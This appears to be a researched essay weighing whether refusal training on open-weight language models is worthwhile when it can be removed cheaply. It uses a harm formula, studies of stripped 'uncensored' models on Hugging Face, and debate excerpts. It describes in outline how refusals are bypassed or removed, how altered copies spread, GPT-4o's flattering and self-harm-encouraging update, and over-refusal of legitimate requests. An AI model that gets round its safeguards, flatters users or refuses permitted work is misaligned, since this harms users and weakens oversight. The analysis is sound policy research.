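# Whether refusal training on open-weight models is worth doing when it can be removed cheaply

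## What refusal training does and what changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and the two gpt-oss models OpenAI published in August 2025. Before publishing such a model, developers usually put it through refusal training, which teaches it to decline requests they judge harmful, such as requests for help building a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can undo this training. Some researchers and developers think it is still useful. Others regard it as security theater, a measure that looks protective but prevents little harm, and would spend the effort elsewhere.

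### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. Training adjusts the weights in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, many of them internet text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network's predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of chemistry, but it does not consistently answer questions or consistently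 decline them.

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Refusal training is part of this stage and usually combines several techniques. The developer may train the model on sample exchanges in which the reply to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind they rated highly. If raters prefer a polite refusal over instructions for a burglary, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. In adversarial training, developers write prompts to trick the model into harmful answers, then train it to refuse those prompts too.

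Refusal training changes what a model will say more than what it knows, because it comes after pretraining. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, according to the research that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and that knowledge is hard to remove once it is in the weights. Refusal training mainly changes which reply the model is likely to give and leaves the knowledge in place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly distinguish between trying to keep a dangerous capability from forming and training a model to resist misuse although it already holds the knowledge. Developers try to keep the capability from forming chiefly by pretraining data filtering, which means leaving text on a dangerous subject out of the data a model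 first learns from.

Refusals are unreliable even in unaltered models. Developers find it hard to specify in advance how a model should behave in every use, so models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless or legitimate ones, an error called over-refusal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that people can get harmful requests through by posing them as poems, while other users complain of over-refusal. The 2025 update cites developers' own figures for major models, which show that attackers given ten tries at a crafted prompt succeeded about half the time. Open-weight models are therefore being compared with models whose refusals also fail. Public weights add a more lasting way around refusals, because someone can alter a model once and share the altered copy instead of needing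 a trick prompt on each occasion.

### The same model, hosted and downloaded

Most people use AI through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, where the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, users can download the weights, and the developer loses nearly every control it would have over a hosted model.

| | Hosted by its developer | Downloaded |
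|---|---|---|
| Record of use | The developer can log requests and look for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing of what the user asks |
| Choice of users | The developer can check identities and close accounts | Anyone with a copy can run it |
| Filters around the model | Classifiers, programs that screen requests and replies, run where the user cannot reach them | A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and the user can switch it off |
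| Repairs | One update reaches everybody | Each holder of a copy chooses whether to take the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can end the service | Existing copies go on working |

In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on terrorist use of technology, treats control after release as the central difference between hosted and open-weight models: a company can update, restrict or withdraw a hosted model and see who is using it for what. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no comparable way to take back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads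 a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. A repository can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but this does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

Companies other than the developer also run open-weight models as a service. These hosts can log requests and add classifiers much as a developer would, but their customers can switch to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

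Developers of hosted models use several layers of protection, including refusal training, so that if one fails another may catch the problem. A downloaded model lacks most of the other layers, and refusal training is often the main protection left. Supporters can cite this as a reason to value refusal training more than on a hosted model, and critics as a reason to worry about relying so heavily on a layer the user can remove.

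The downloader also has little independent information about how reliable that layer is. Hadley observes that there are hundreds of public benchmarks of what models can do, but almost nothing systematic on whether they are safe to use. Developers test safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results.

Despite these losses of control, publishing weights has several benefits. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open release lets people without that money adapt one for uses such as a minority language or medical note-taking. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and outside researchers can study the model directly, including for safety. Industry support is broad. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes an open letter in favour of open weights that Microsoft,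 NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies had signed the month before. The debate over refusals is narrower than the one over openness, because it is about what developers should do to a model before release, assuming they will keep publishing weights.

### Removal, and who bothers with it

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals at little cost, and people who have done so share the modified copies. Casper and colleagues count thousands of these. In the 2026 report, however, Bengio and colleagues write that many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the report's concern is with highly motivated malicious actors.

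The remark is more convincing about incentive than about skill. Once one person has published a stripped copy, others only need to find it and run it. Michigan Public also reported in May 2026 that removal, which used to take time and deep expertise, had become dramatically more accessible within months. But people who are content with the released model have no reason to look for a stripped one, however easy it is to find. Bengio and colleagues don't give a figure for "many", and one is hard to get because developers cannot see what happens on users' machines.

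### Two positions

People who think refusal training is worthwhile argue that most people who might misuse a model are not strongly motivated, so a small obstacle will deter a good share of them. They compare it to locking a front door, which is worth doing even though it won't stop a burglar who is prepared to break a window. Some extend the argument to the gravest crimes, arguing that most people who attempt mass killing are incompetent and put in little work. Astral Codex Ten supports this with the fact that the median number of deaths is zero in the incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist events that involved no state. The essay uses that figure to argue against rushing to ban open weights, and does not defend refusals. A median of zero is also compatible with a rare attack that kills thousands.

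Defenders of refusal training also argue that it matters for people who never modify the weights. These people get the model's behaviour as released, including when somebody in distress asks about suicide or when a small company builds a product on the model without adding its own protections.

Bengio and colleagues supply the main premise of this view but don't argue the whole case for it. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba act as if they hold this view, since they build safeguards into the open-weight models they release. This is weak evidence of what they believe, however, because a company could expect bad publicity if its new model would answer anything on the day of release, whatever the company thought about the long-term effect.

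Critics argue that the people who could do the most damage have every reason to remove a model's refusals, and that once one of them has done so, the rest can use the modified model. Astral Codex Ten points out that even if a developer trains a model not to hack, anyone can download the weights and train it to hack. On this view, refusal training may be harmful as well as ineffective, because it lets a developer present a model as safe when its dangerous knowledge is intact.

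The critics disagree about what to do instead. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* recommends filtering the training data, arguing that a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. The technical agenda he wrote with colleagues focuses on safeguards that users cannot trivially disable, so it leaves out ordinary safety training. They add that the measures they omit may still be crucial, so "security theater" would overstate their view. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for stronger built-in safeguards, more resilient societies and clear thresholds for open release. Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would rather build models that follow instructions and add system-level safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers, account checks and hosting rules. They fear that training a model to act on its own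 values makes it harder to steer.

Another objection is that refusals restrict freedom. A programmer who writes software for removing refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this stifles intellectual life. Security researchers and police forces also have legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse. This objection is hard to reconcile with the charge that refusal training is theater. If refusals are so easy to remove that they stop no one, they cannot burden legitimate users much, because those users can also get a copy with the refusals removed. Any burden on legitimate users is therefore some evidence that refusals also hinder people with worse purposes. A critic can hold both complaints only by showing that law-abiding users put up with refusals while harmful users bypass them.

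The two camps differ less than their slogans suggest on whether a safeguard must be impossible to remove. Casper and colleagues concede that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that the best anyone can hope for is to make harmful alteration sufficiently difficult. The camps disagree about how much difficulty is worth adding, and for whom.

### Ordinary users, casual misusers and determined actors

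Much of the dispute comes from people having different users in mind. Ordinary users mean no harm and run the model as released, directly or inside someone else's product. They won't remove the refusals, so it hardly matters to them that someone could. They get the full benefit when the model declines to encourage self-harm, and the full downside when it refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

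Casual misuse is harmful use by people who put in little effort and have no special skill. A refusal may stop them, or they may just turn to another model, a search engine or a copy with its refusal training removed. Anecdotes are of limited help in finding out which happens. Michigan Public reports that a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended software for removing them. The safeguards seem very easy to get around in that case, but this person had already found a cybercrime forum and taken the trouble to ask. We can learn little from the exchange about people who would give up after one refusal.

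Hardly anyone claims that refusal training will stop a determined actor, meaning a person or group willing to spend time, money or skill to get past a safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This case bears more directly on the loss of oversight than on refusals, because image generators are not chat models, but it shows people with a strong motive seeking out altered models and using them at scale.

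The boundaries between these groups shift. As copies with the refusals removed become easier to find, less effort separates a casual misuser from a determined one, and a person can go from idle curiosity to serious intent within a week. Refusal training could also be worth a good deal for ordinary users while doing nothing against determined actors. Its overall value would then depend on how many people are in each group, how much harm each could do, and what drawbacks the training has.

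## How to count the value of a safeguard that can be removed

Neither camp usually sets out its case for or against refusal training as a sum. For any one group of people who might misuse a model, the benefit is:

**harm prevented = N × h × q × (1 − s)**

The group makes N harmful attempts in a given period, such as a year, and an average attempt does harm h when the person gets the help they asked for. If the model answered everyone, the total harm would be N × h. The model refuses with probability q, and a person it refuses gets the same help anyway with probability s, by rewording the request, switching to another model, searching the web or finding a stripped copy. Refusals therefore prevent a share q × (1 − s) of the total harm.

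The numbers in this example are invented. Casual misusers make many attempts that each do little harm. The determined actors are committed individuals, who do more harm per attempt, and a few organised groups, which do a great deal.

| Group | N | h | q | s | Harm with no refusals | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 9,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 9,000 | 5,400 |
| Committed individuals | 990 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9,900 | 792 |
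| Organised groups | 10 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | | 28,900 | 6,192 |

Refusals prevent 6,192 of 28,900 units of harm, or about 21%. Nearly all of the prevented harm would have come from casual misusers, who cause less than a third of all harm. A defender could point out that refusals stop 60% of the harm from the largest group. A critic could reply that refusals stop none of the ten attempts that cause over a third of all harm.

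The result is sensitive to s. If three quarters of the casual misusers who are refused found the same help elsewhere, instead of one quarter, the total harm prevented would fall to 2,592 units, about 9%. Among the committed individuals, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.8 would double the harm prevented, because refusals would stop twice as many people.

### What each side is claiming

The fact that a safeguard can be removed shows that s can be 1 for some people, but not how many people those are or how much of the harm they do. To justify calling the safeguard "security theater", a critic has to show either that s is close to 1 for casual misusers too, or that casual misusers do so little harm that stopping them hardly matters.

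Critics have an argument that s is high for casual misusers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential users of an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. It argues that the tiers matter less than what passes between them. In the formula, s for ordinary users therefore depends on what the more capable tiers publish.

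The value of s may be lower for the largest models. In the same document, Tse and colleagues note that serving and altering these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A casual misuser may be able to download a stripped copy but lack the hardware to run it. This barrier disappears if somebody hosts the stripped copy as a service, or if a smaller model can give the same help.

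Defenders of refusal training are claiming that s is well below 1 for a group that does a meaningful share of the harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar claim about add-on safeguards such as content filters, describing them as trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated actors. It doesn't extend this claim to refusal training or put a number on it, but the same reasoning applies to refusals, which take more trouble to remove than a separate filter does to switch off.

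Some disagreements are about q or h. People who point to trick prompts are arguing that q is low. People who worry mainly about biological weapons think h is so large for a few actors that the casual group hardly counts. If h rises for the organised groups as models become more capable, refusal training still prevents 6,192 units of harm, but those units are a smaller share of the total.

### Where marginal risk comes in

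Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that assessments of open-weight models should focus on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. They note, for example, that an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Counting every accurate answer as new harm would therefore overstate the danger. In January 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

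Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. An analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, estimates the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They say the gaps make those studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but do not make them wrong.

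Marginal risk affects both h and s in the formula. It affects h because an attempt may do some harm even without the model. If a scammer would have sent similar messages anyway, h should include only the extra damage that the model's help makes possible. Marginal risk affects s because a refused person can turn to the web or other models.

It also limits how much harm refusal training can prevent. Let m be the chance that a person would have found the same help if the developer had never released the model. Releasing it without refusals then adds N × h × (1 − m) units of harm. Refusal training can't prevent more than this, because s is at least as high as m. Whatever help was available before the release is still available afterwards, along with copies of the new model that have had their refusals removed. If m were 0.15 (also an invented figure) for the casual misusers in the example, releasing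 the model would add 7,650 units of harm without refusals and 2,250 with them. The difference is the 5,400 units in the table.

If releasing a model adds almost no marginal risk, as some defenders of open release argue, then refusal training on that model prevents almost nothing. Refusals can do a lot of good only if the model offers casual misusers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, so people who think refusals are valuable have to accept that releasing the model without them would add risk.

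Refusal training can also have a low value for very different reasons, as two cases from Kapoor and colleagues show. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, since once someone shares a model altered for the purpose, people with no expertise can use it. Here m is low and s is high, so the release does harm that refusals can't prevent. For finding software vulnerabilities automatically, they judged the marginal risk to be low, which makes m high and leaves refusals little to prevent. That judgement, from February 2024, is out of date. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine attack scenarios they modelled, although they compared AI with no AI, not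 open models with closed ones.

### Compared with what?

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. With the later baseline, each new model can look as if it adds little risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases across successive releases can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable.

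*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes safety frameworks that let a company lower its mitigations if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. This has some logic, because a competitor's unguarded model raises s for everyone else's refusals. But suppose two developers publish equally capable models, and casual misusers will try both and then give up. If both models always refuse, s is 0 and the refusals stop all of these misusers. If one developer drops its refusals, s becomes 1 for the other, which could then drop its own without adding any harm. The second developer would be right that its refusal training no longer had any value on its own, yet the two models' refusals together had prevented all of the harm. The value of refusal training on one model therefore depends on how many other developers keep it up.

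### Counting in hours

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published counterpart to the formula, worked out for hosted assistants. It multiplies the expected number of attempts by the damage from a success and the average chance of success, then subtracts the same figure for a world without the assistant. It uses time in place of s. The developer pays a team of testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards, records how long this takes, and adds those hours to the time a misuser would need.

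Suppose 100 hours of work with an unguarded assistant gives a novice a 10% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40 hours. The novice would then need 140 hours for the same chance. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that people are unwilling to spend the extra time.

Clymer and colleagues don't apply this to open-weight models. On a hosted service the extra hours can keep adding up, whereas someone using a copy with the refusal training removed spends extra time only once, to find the copy and get it running. Their model counts only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks, and an extra afternoon would hardly matter to someone that committed. For someone who meant to spend ten minutes, an afternoon is a long time.

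Clymer and colleagues' model assumes that safeguards work only by using up time. This leaves out some of the benefits that defenders of refusal training have in mind. A refusal might also make somebody think again, or stop a person who doesn't know that copies without the safeguard exist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### The costs

The formula covers only benefits. Four costs have to be set against them.

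Legitimate users lose something when a model mistakenly refuses them, and how much they lose depends partly on whether they can get the help elsewhere. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) treats both excessive refusal and refusals that people can get around as harms in their own right, and links excessive refusal to a loss of agency. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that simulates human behaviour, including toxic speech, which the safety measures on most closed models would suppress. Researchers using an open-weight model can remove the refusals, so they lose the time it takes to do that. Because legitimate requests probably far outnumber harmful ones, even a small loss per mistaken refusal could cancel the benefit of refusal training.

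A person who tires of mistaken refusals may switch to a stripped copy for everything and lose protections that would have helped them, for example in a crisis. Their demand may also encourage people to make more stripped copies and make them easier to find, which would raise s for casual misusers.

Refusal training can do harm by giving false assurance. A developer or regulator who believes that refusals make a model safe may allow a release they would otherwise have held back. In the example, refusals prevent 6,192 units of harm and leave 22,708 in place. If the developer released the model only because of its refusals, any of the remaining harm that would not have happened without the release counts against refusal training, and it could easily exceed the harm prevented. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too much on safeguards designed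 to survive alteration, which are meant to be sturdier than ordinary refusals. Tse and colleagues add that the tests can mislead reviewers into thinking a safeguard is more durable than it is. They propose basing the release decision on what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights. This would largely remove the problem, because a developer that judged the model as if it had no refusals would gain no false confidence from adding them.

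Refusal training takes staff time and computing power that could go to other protections. But it may take little extra effort for an open release if the developer also offers the model as a hosted service and needs refusals there anyway. Z.AI, for instance, offered GLM-5.3 through its own service before publishing the weights.

### Which terms anyone has measured

The easiest term to measure is q. A developer can give the model a set of harmful requests and count the refusals, and outside testers can do the same with published weights. The result depends on the requests chosen, and people who intend harm may phrase theirs differently. Testers can count mistaken refusals the same way, using harmless requests, but the count doesn't measure how much each one affects the user.

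Some fields have rough estimates for N and h. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, their chance of success and the damage. The experts disagreed far more about the quantities than about the probabilities. Errors in q and s still matter, though. When s is close to 1, an error of a few hundredths can double or halve the estimated harm prevented.

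It also matters which people the estimates are for. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or ungrounded. Zhang proposes describing attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Of these, time horizon is closest to persistence, which probably matters most for whether a casual misuser looks for a way past a refusal.

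The term s is the hardest to measure because researchers would have to follow people after a refusal and find out whether they gave up. Counting downloads of models with the refusal training removed is only a partial substitute, because the counts don't show what people wanted or whether a refusal led them to download. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be, and how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

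Developers have done little of the testing that would help. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Even following all four practices would mainly improve knowledge of the models, while s depends at least as much on what people do after a model refuses a request.

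## How many people use copies with the refusals removed

Looking for a copy with the refusals removed leaves a clearer public record than the other ways a refused person might get the same help. Most of these copies are on Hugging Face, where researchers can count them and see how often most models are downloaded.

### Downloads in 2025

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words that publishers use to advertise missing safeguards, such as "uncensored" and "unsafe". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, most of them holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

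Sokhansanj also tested whether the modified models refuse less by giving 50 prompts to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. The modified models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The comparison group is small, and one of its five models complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some prompts asked for content that breaks Chinese rules but that most people elsewhere would consider harmless, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. The unmodified models complied with almost no requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script, while the modified ones complied with more than three quarters.

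In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with more models. They gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them. The models without safeguards answered 69% of the prompts, and the others answered 23%.

On Sokhansanj's prompts, q in the value formula was about 0.8 for the unmodified models. Someone who finds a stripped copy may still not get an answer, since the altered models declined or failed to answer between a fifth and a third of the prompts. Hadley notes that removing refusals can measurably degrade a model's performance, so the answers may also be worse.

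### A share of about 2%, very roughly

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's own logs to count downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Their paper, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, gives a total of 2.2 billion downloads and, elsewhere, 1.7 billion unique downloads. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million is 2.0% of the first figure and 2.5% of the second.

Neither figure is a true share, because the two studies counted differently. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, while Sokhansanj had to use public totals that include repeats, so someone who runs a model on several rented machines may be counted several times. Removing the repeats would lower the share. But Longpre and colleagues also included models that generate images and speech or classify text, while Sokhansanj counted only language models. Comparing stripped copies only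 with other language models would raise the share.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), which covers only language models, gives more than 3 billion downloads for about 1,500 prominent models between November 2023 and March 2026. Sokhansanj's figure would be 1.4% of that total, but Sokhansanj's count ends six months earlier. Longpre and colleagues found fewer downloads than the report did, even though they counted 851,000 models of all kinds. The report's later end date explains some of the difference, and different ways of counting probably explain much of the rest.

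Several other things distort the share:

- **Hidden counts.** Sokhansanj could get no download figure for 837 of the repositories, almost a tenth of them.
- **Other sites.** Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms, where downloads don't add to Hugging Face's total.
- **Keywords.** Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also catches models made for interactive fiction whose refusals may be intact. A publisher who removes refusals without advertising it would escape the search. When Lin and colleagues tried sorting models by a similar list of keywords, they got 74% right.
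- **Hosted use.** A company can download an ordinary open-weight model once and serve it to any number of customers, so downloads understate how much people use it. On 3 October 2025 Sokhansanj looked at a large marketplace where customers pay to use hosted models and found one uncensored model among 529.

Judging by the marketplace figure, stripped copies seem to have made up an even smaller share of use than of downloads. But people who want such a model may not go to a mainstream marketplace. Lin and colleagues used seven directories of AI tools to find 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards, some for erotic role-play and others for hacking.

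As well as using keywords, Lin and colleagues traced which models and training datasets publishers had used to make other models, then inferred which models lacked safeguards. As of July 2025, they identified 11,598 such models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That comes to about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total.

Much of the difference between the two counts comes from which models they include. Lin and colleagues included models that nobody had ever trained to refuse, and the most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, was an ordinary base model from the French developer Mistral. The ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million of the 179 million downloads. Sokhansanj's narrower count is therefore the better guide to how many people use copies with the refusals removed. The wider count also matters for s, the chance that a refused person gets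 the same help anyway, because that person can turn to a model that never learned to refuse, although a base model is a poor substitute for a chatbot.

### Counting again in 2026

Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with at least one of three labels for such models.

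The most detailed recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, listed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It discarded about 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026.

| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number |
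|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Language models without safeguards, including some never trained to refuse | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Language models matching any of a list of keywords, including role-play | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories connected with removing refusals, published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | over 6,000 |
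| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

The smaller figures in the table cover narrower categories, so they don't show that the number of stripped copies fell by half in the spring of 2026. Sokhansanj's 8,608 covers every method of removal, along with role-play models, while Michigan Public's 6,000 covers one method. The tenfold rise since 2024 is also for that method alone. Some publishers may have switched to it from older methods, in which case the total would have grown more slowly.

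The 10a Labs figure is the best of the five for measuring supply, because the researchers removed false matches. But only 3,471 of the repositories it counts hold an original altered model. Another 8,164 hold repackaged versions of those models, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers, and most of the rest hold blends of several models.

Releases sped up in late 2025. According to 10a Labs, publishers released about 89 originals a month until a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Hugging Face as a whole was also growing. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, so the 12,360 were a little under half a percent of the total. Sokhansanj's 8,608 were a similar share of the roughly 2 million in September 2025.

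These repository counts could rise a great deal without many more people using stripped copies. Compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories Sokhansanj counted but only 10.1% of the downloads. Many repositories may have hardly any users, but others are fairly popular. One altered version of an Alibaba model had about 216,000 downloads when it was tested for a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

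### From altering a model to choosing one

Casual misuse depends mostly on how much work it takes to get a model that doesn't refuse. Choosing a ready-made copy takes much less work than altering a model.

Repackagers have made it easier to choose a copy. Of the copies 10a Labs found, 41% had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. One group of volunteers takes public requests for models to convert and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. Most downloads come from a few familiar accounts, with 20 supplying 85.8% of them in Sokhansanj's data.

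People who run a copy themselves still have to download a large file, often around 16 gigabytes, and install software. Hosted access removes both steps. In September 2026 SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, described a new company that lets customers use altered open-weight models through a web browser. The company presents the service as a way for security teams to study attacks, and customers can add their own safeguards. At the time, the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

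Paid access of this kind was on sale well before September. 10a Labs describes another company that was already selling an uncensored language model for $0.20 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), a price almost anyone can afford. Earlier still, the web applications that Lin and colleagues found in 2025 included a role-play service that people could use without knowing what model weights were. It reportedly had 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

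Hosting also makes larger models available to casual users. Hadley cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters is too big for anyone to run at home. The company that SC Media described already offers an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Hosted access is riskier for people who mean harm, because the company running the service could keep records and close their accounts.

There is some evidence that use of stripped models depends more on how easy they are to use than on how many exist. 10a Labs also counted public software projects that build on stripped models or recommend them. Developers started about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new stripped models, and coincided with improvements to a catalogue that lets developers install a model with a single command. One family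 of models, available in that catalogue by default, accounts for 30% of the projects.

The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the increase, and the people starting these projects are developers, who may behave differently from casual misusers. Still, plenty of stripped models were available before mid-2025, and many more developers used them once installation was simple. That supports the defenders' premise that a little extra effort puts people off. It also weakens the case for refusal training, because stripped copies keep getting easier to get, and casual misusers will tend to use them more as each step disappears.

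### What this says about s

Suppose a is the chance that a refused person finds a copy with the refusals removed and gets it working, and b is the chance that the copy then gives them the same help. Then s is at least a × b, and other ways around a refusal could make it higher.

Altered models complied with 69% to 80% of harmful prompts in the tests, which gives a rough idea of b. But b could be higher, because somebody could try a second copy if the first one refused, or lower, because a compliant answer can still be wrong or less useful than the original model's would have been.

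The download data reveal very little about a, because the same share of users running stripped copies is consistent with very different values of a. Suppose 1,000 people run open-weight models, 20 of them (2%) use a stripped copy, and 25 have had a harmful request refused. If all 20 users of stripped copies are among those 25, a is 20/25, or 0.8, and with b at 0.8, s is at least 0.64. But if 19 of the 20 chose a stripped copy to write fiction or to avoid mistaken refusals, only one refused person switched, so a is 1/25, or 0.04, and this route contributes only about 0.03 to s.

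The low share of downloads suggests that most people who run open-weight models keep the refusals. This is weaker support for refusal training than it may seem, because most of those people probably never make a harmful request. A small share can also be a large number of downloads. If one in a hundred of Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads came from somebody who meant harm, that would be about 430,000.

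The best clues about users' intent come from what they build. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, at 16% each. These are percentages of projects, and one popular project could have more users than hundreds of others. They also leave out people who only download a model and talk to it.

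Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums. Members mostly wanted these models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking, and experienced users gave newcomers detailed help. For members of such forums, *a* is probably close to 1, but joining one takes more effort than most casual misusers would make.

Even when a user's intent seems clear, it may be unclear whether the model contributed to any harm. Michigan Public reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. Even if the claim is true, we can't tell from it whether the model gave correct information, whether the same information was on the web, or whether a refusal would have made the person stop.

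## What casual users do when a model refuses and when it does not

Download counts show how many people fetch a stripped copy. A refused person may also give up, reword the request or open another app, but Hugging Face has no record of these responses. In place of that data, defenders of refusal training offer a claim about motivation. A commenter stated it plainly in a 2026 LessWrong exchange under a short post by Nina Panickssery, who has co-written research on how language models refuse.

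### The front-door argument

Panickssery wants developers to build AI systems that do what their users ask, and to prevent catastrophic misuse with controls around the model. A commenter objected that open-weight models already account for a substantial share of the world's AI use and that anyone can run them without such controls, which leaves the values trained into the model as the main protection. People can train refusals away, the commenter wrote, but most don't bother, although those trying to cause a catastrophe would have more reason to.

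Panickssery asked which risks refusal training would reduce, comparing a model that refuses with an obedient model published with a classifier attached. She argued that a motivated person would get past either one. A lazy person would have an easier time with the obedient model, but she thought this was probably a minor drawback compared with the benefit of giving many different people an AI that serves their own aims.

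The commenter answered that a classifier is far easier to remove than refusals. They compared refusals to a locked front door, which cuts crime substantially even though a burglar can climb through a window, because most people who want to do harm aren't that motivated. The commenter guessed that refusals would prevent most potential harm, even if they did nothing against catastrophic misuse.

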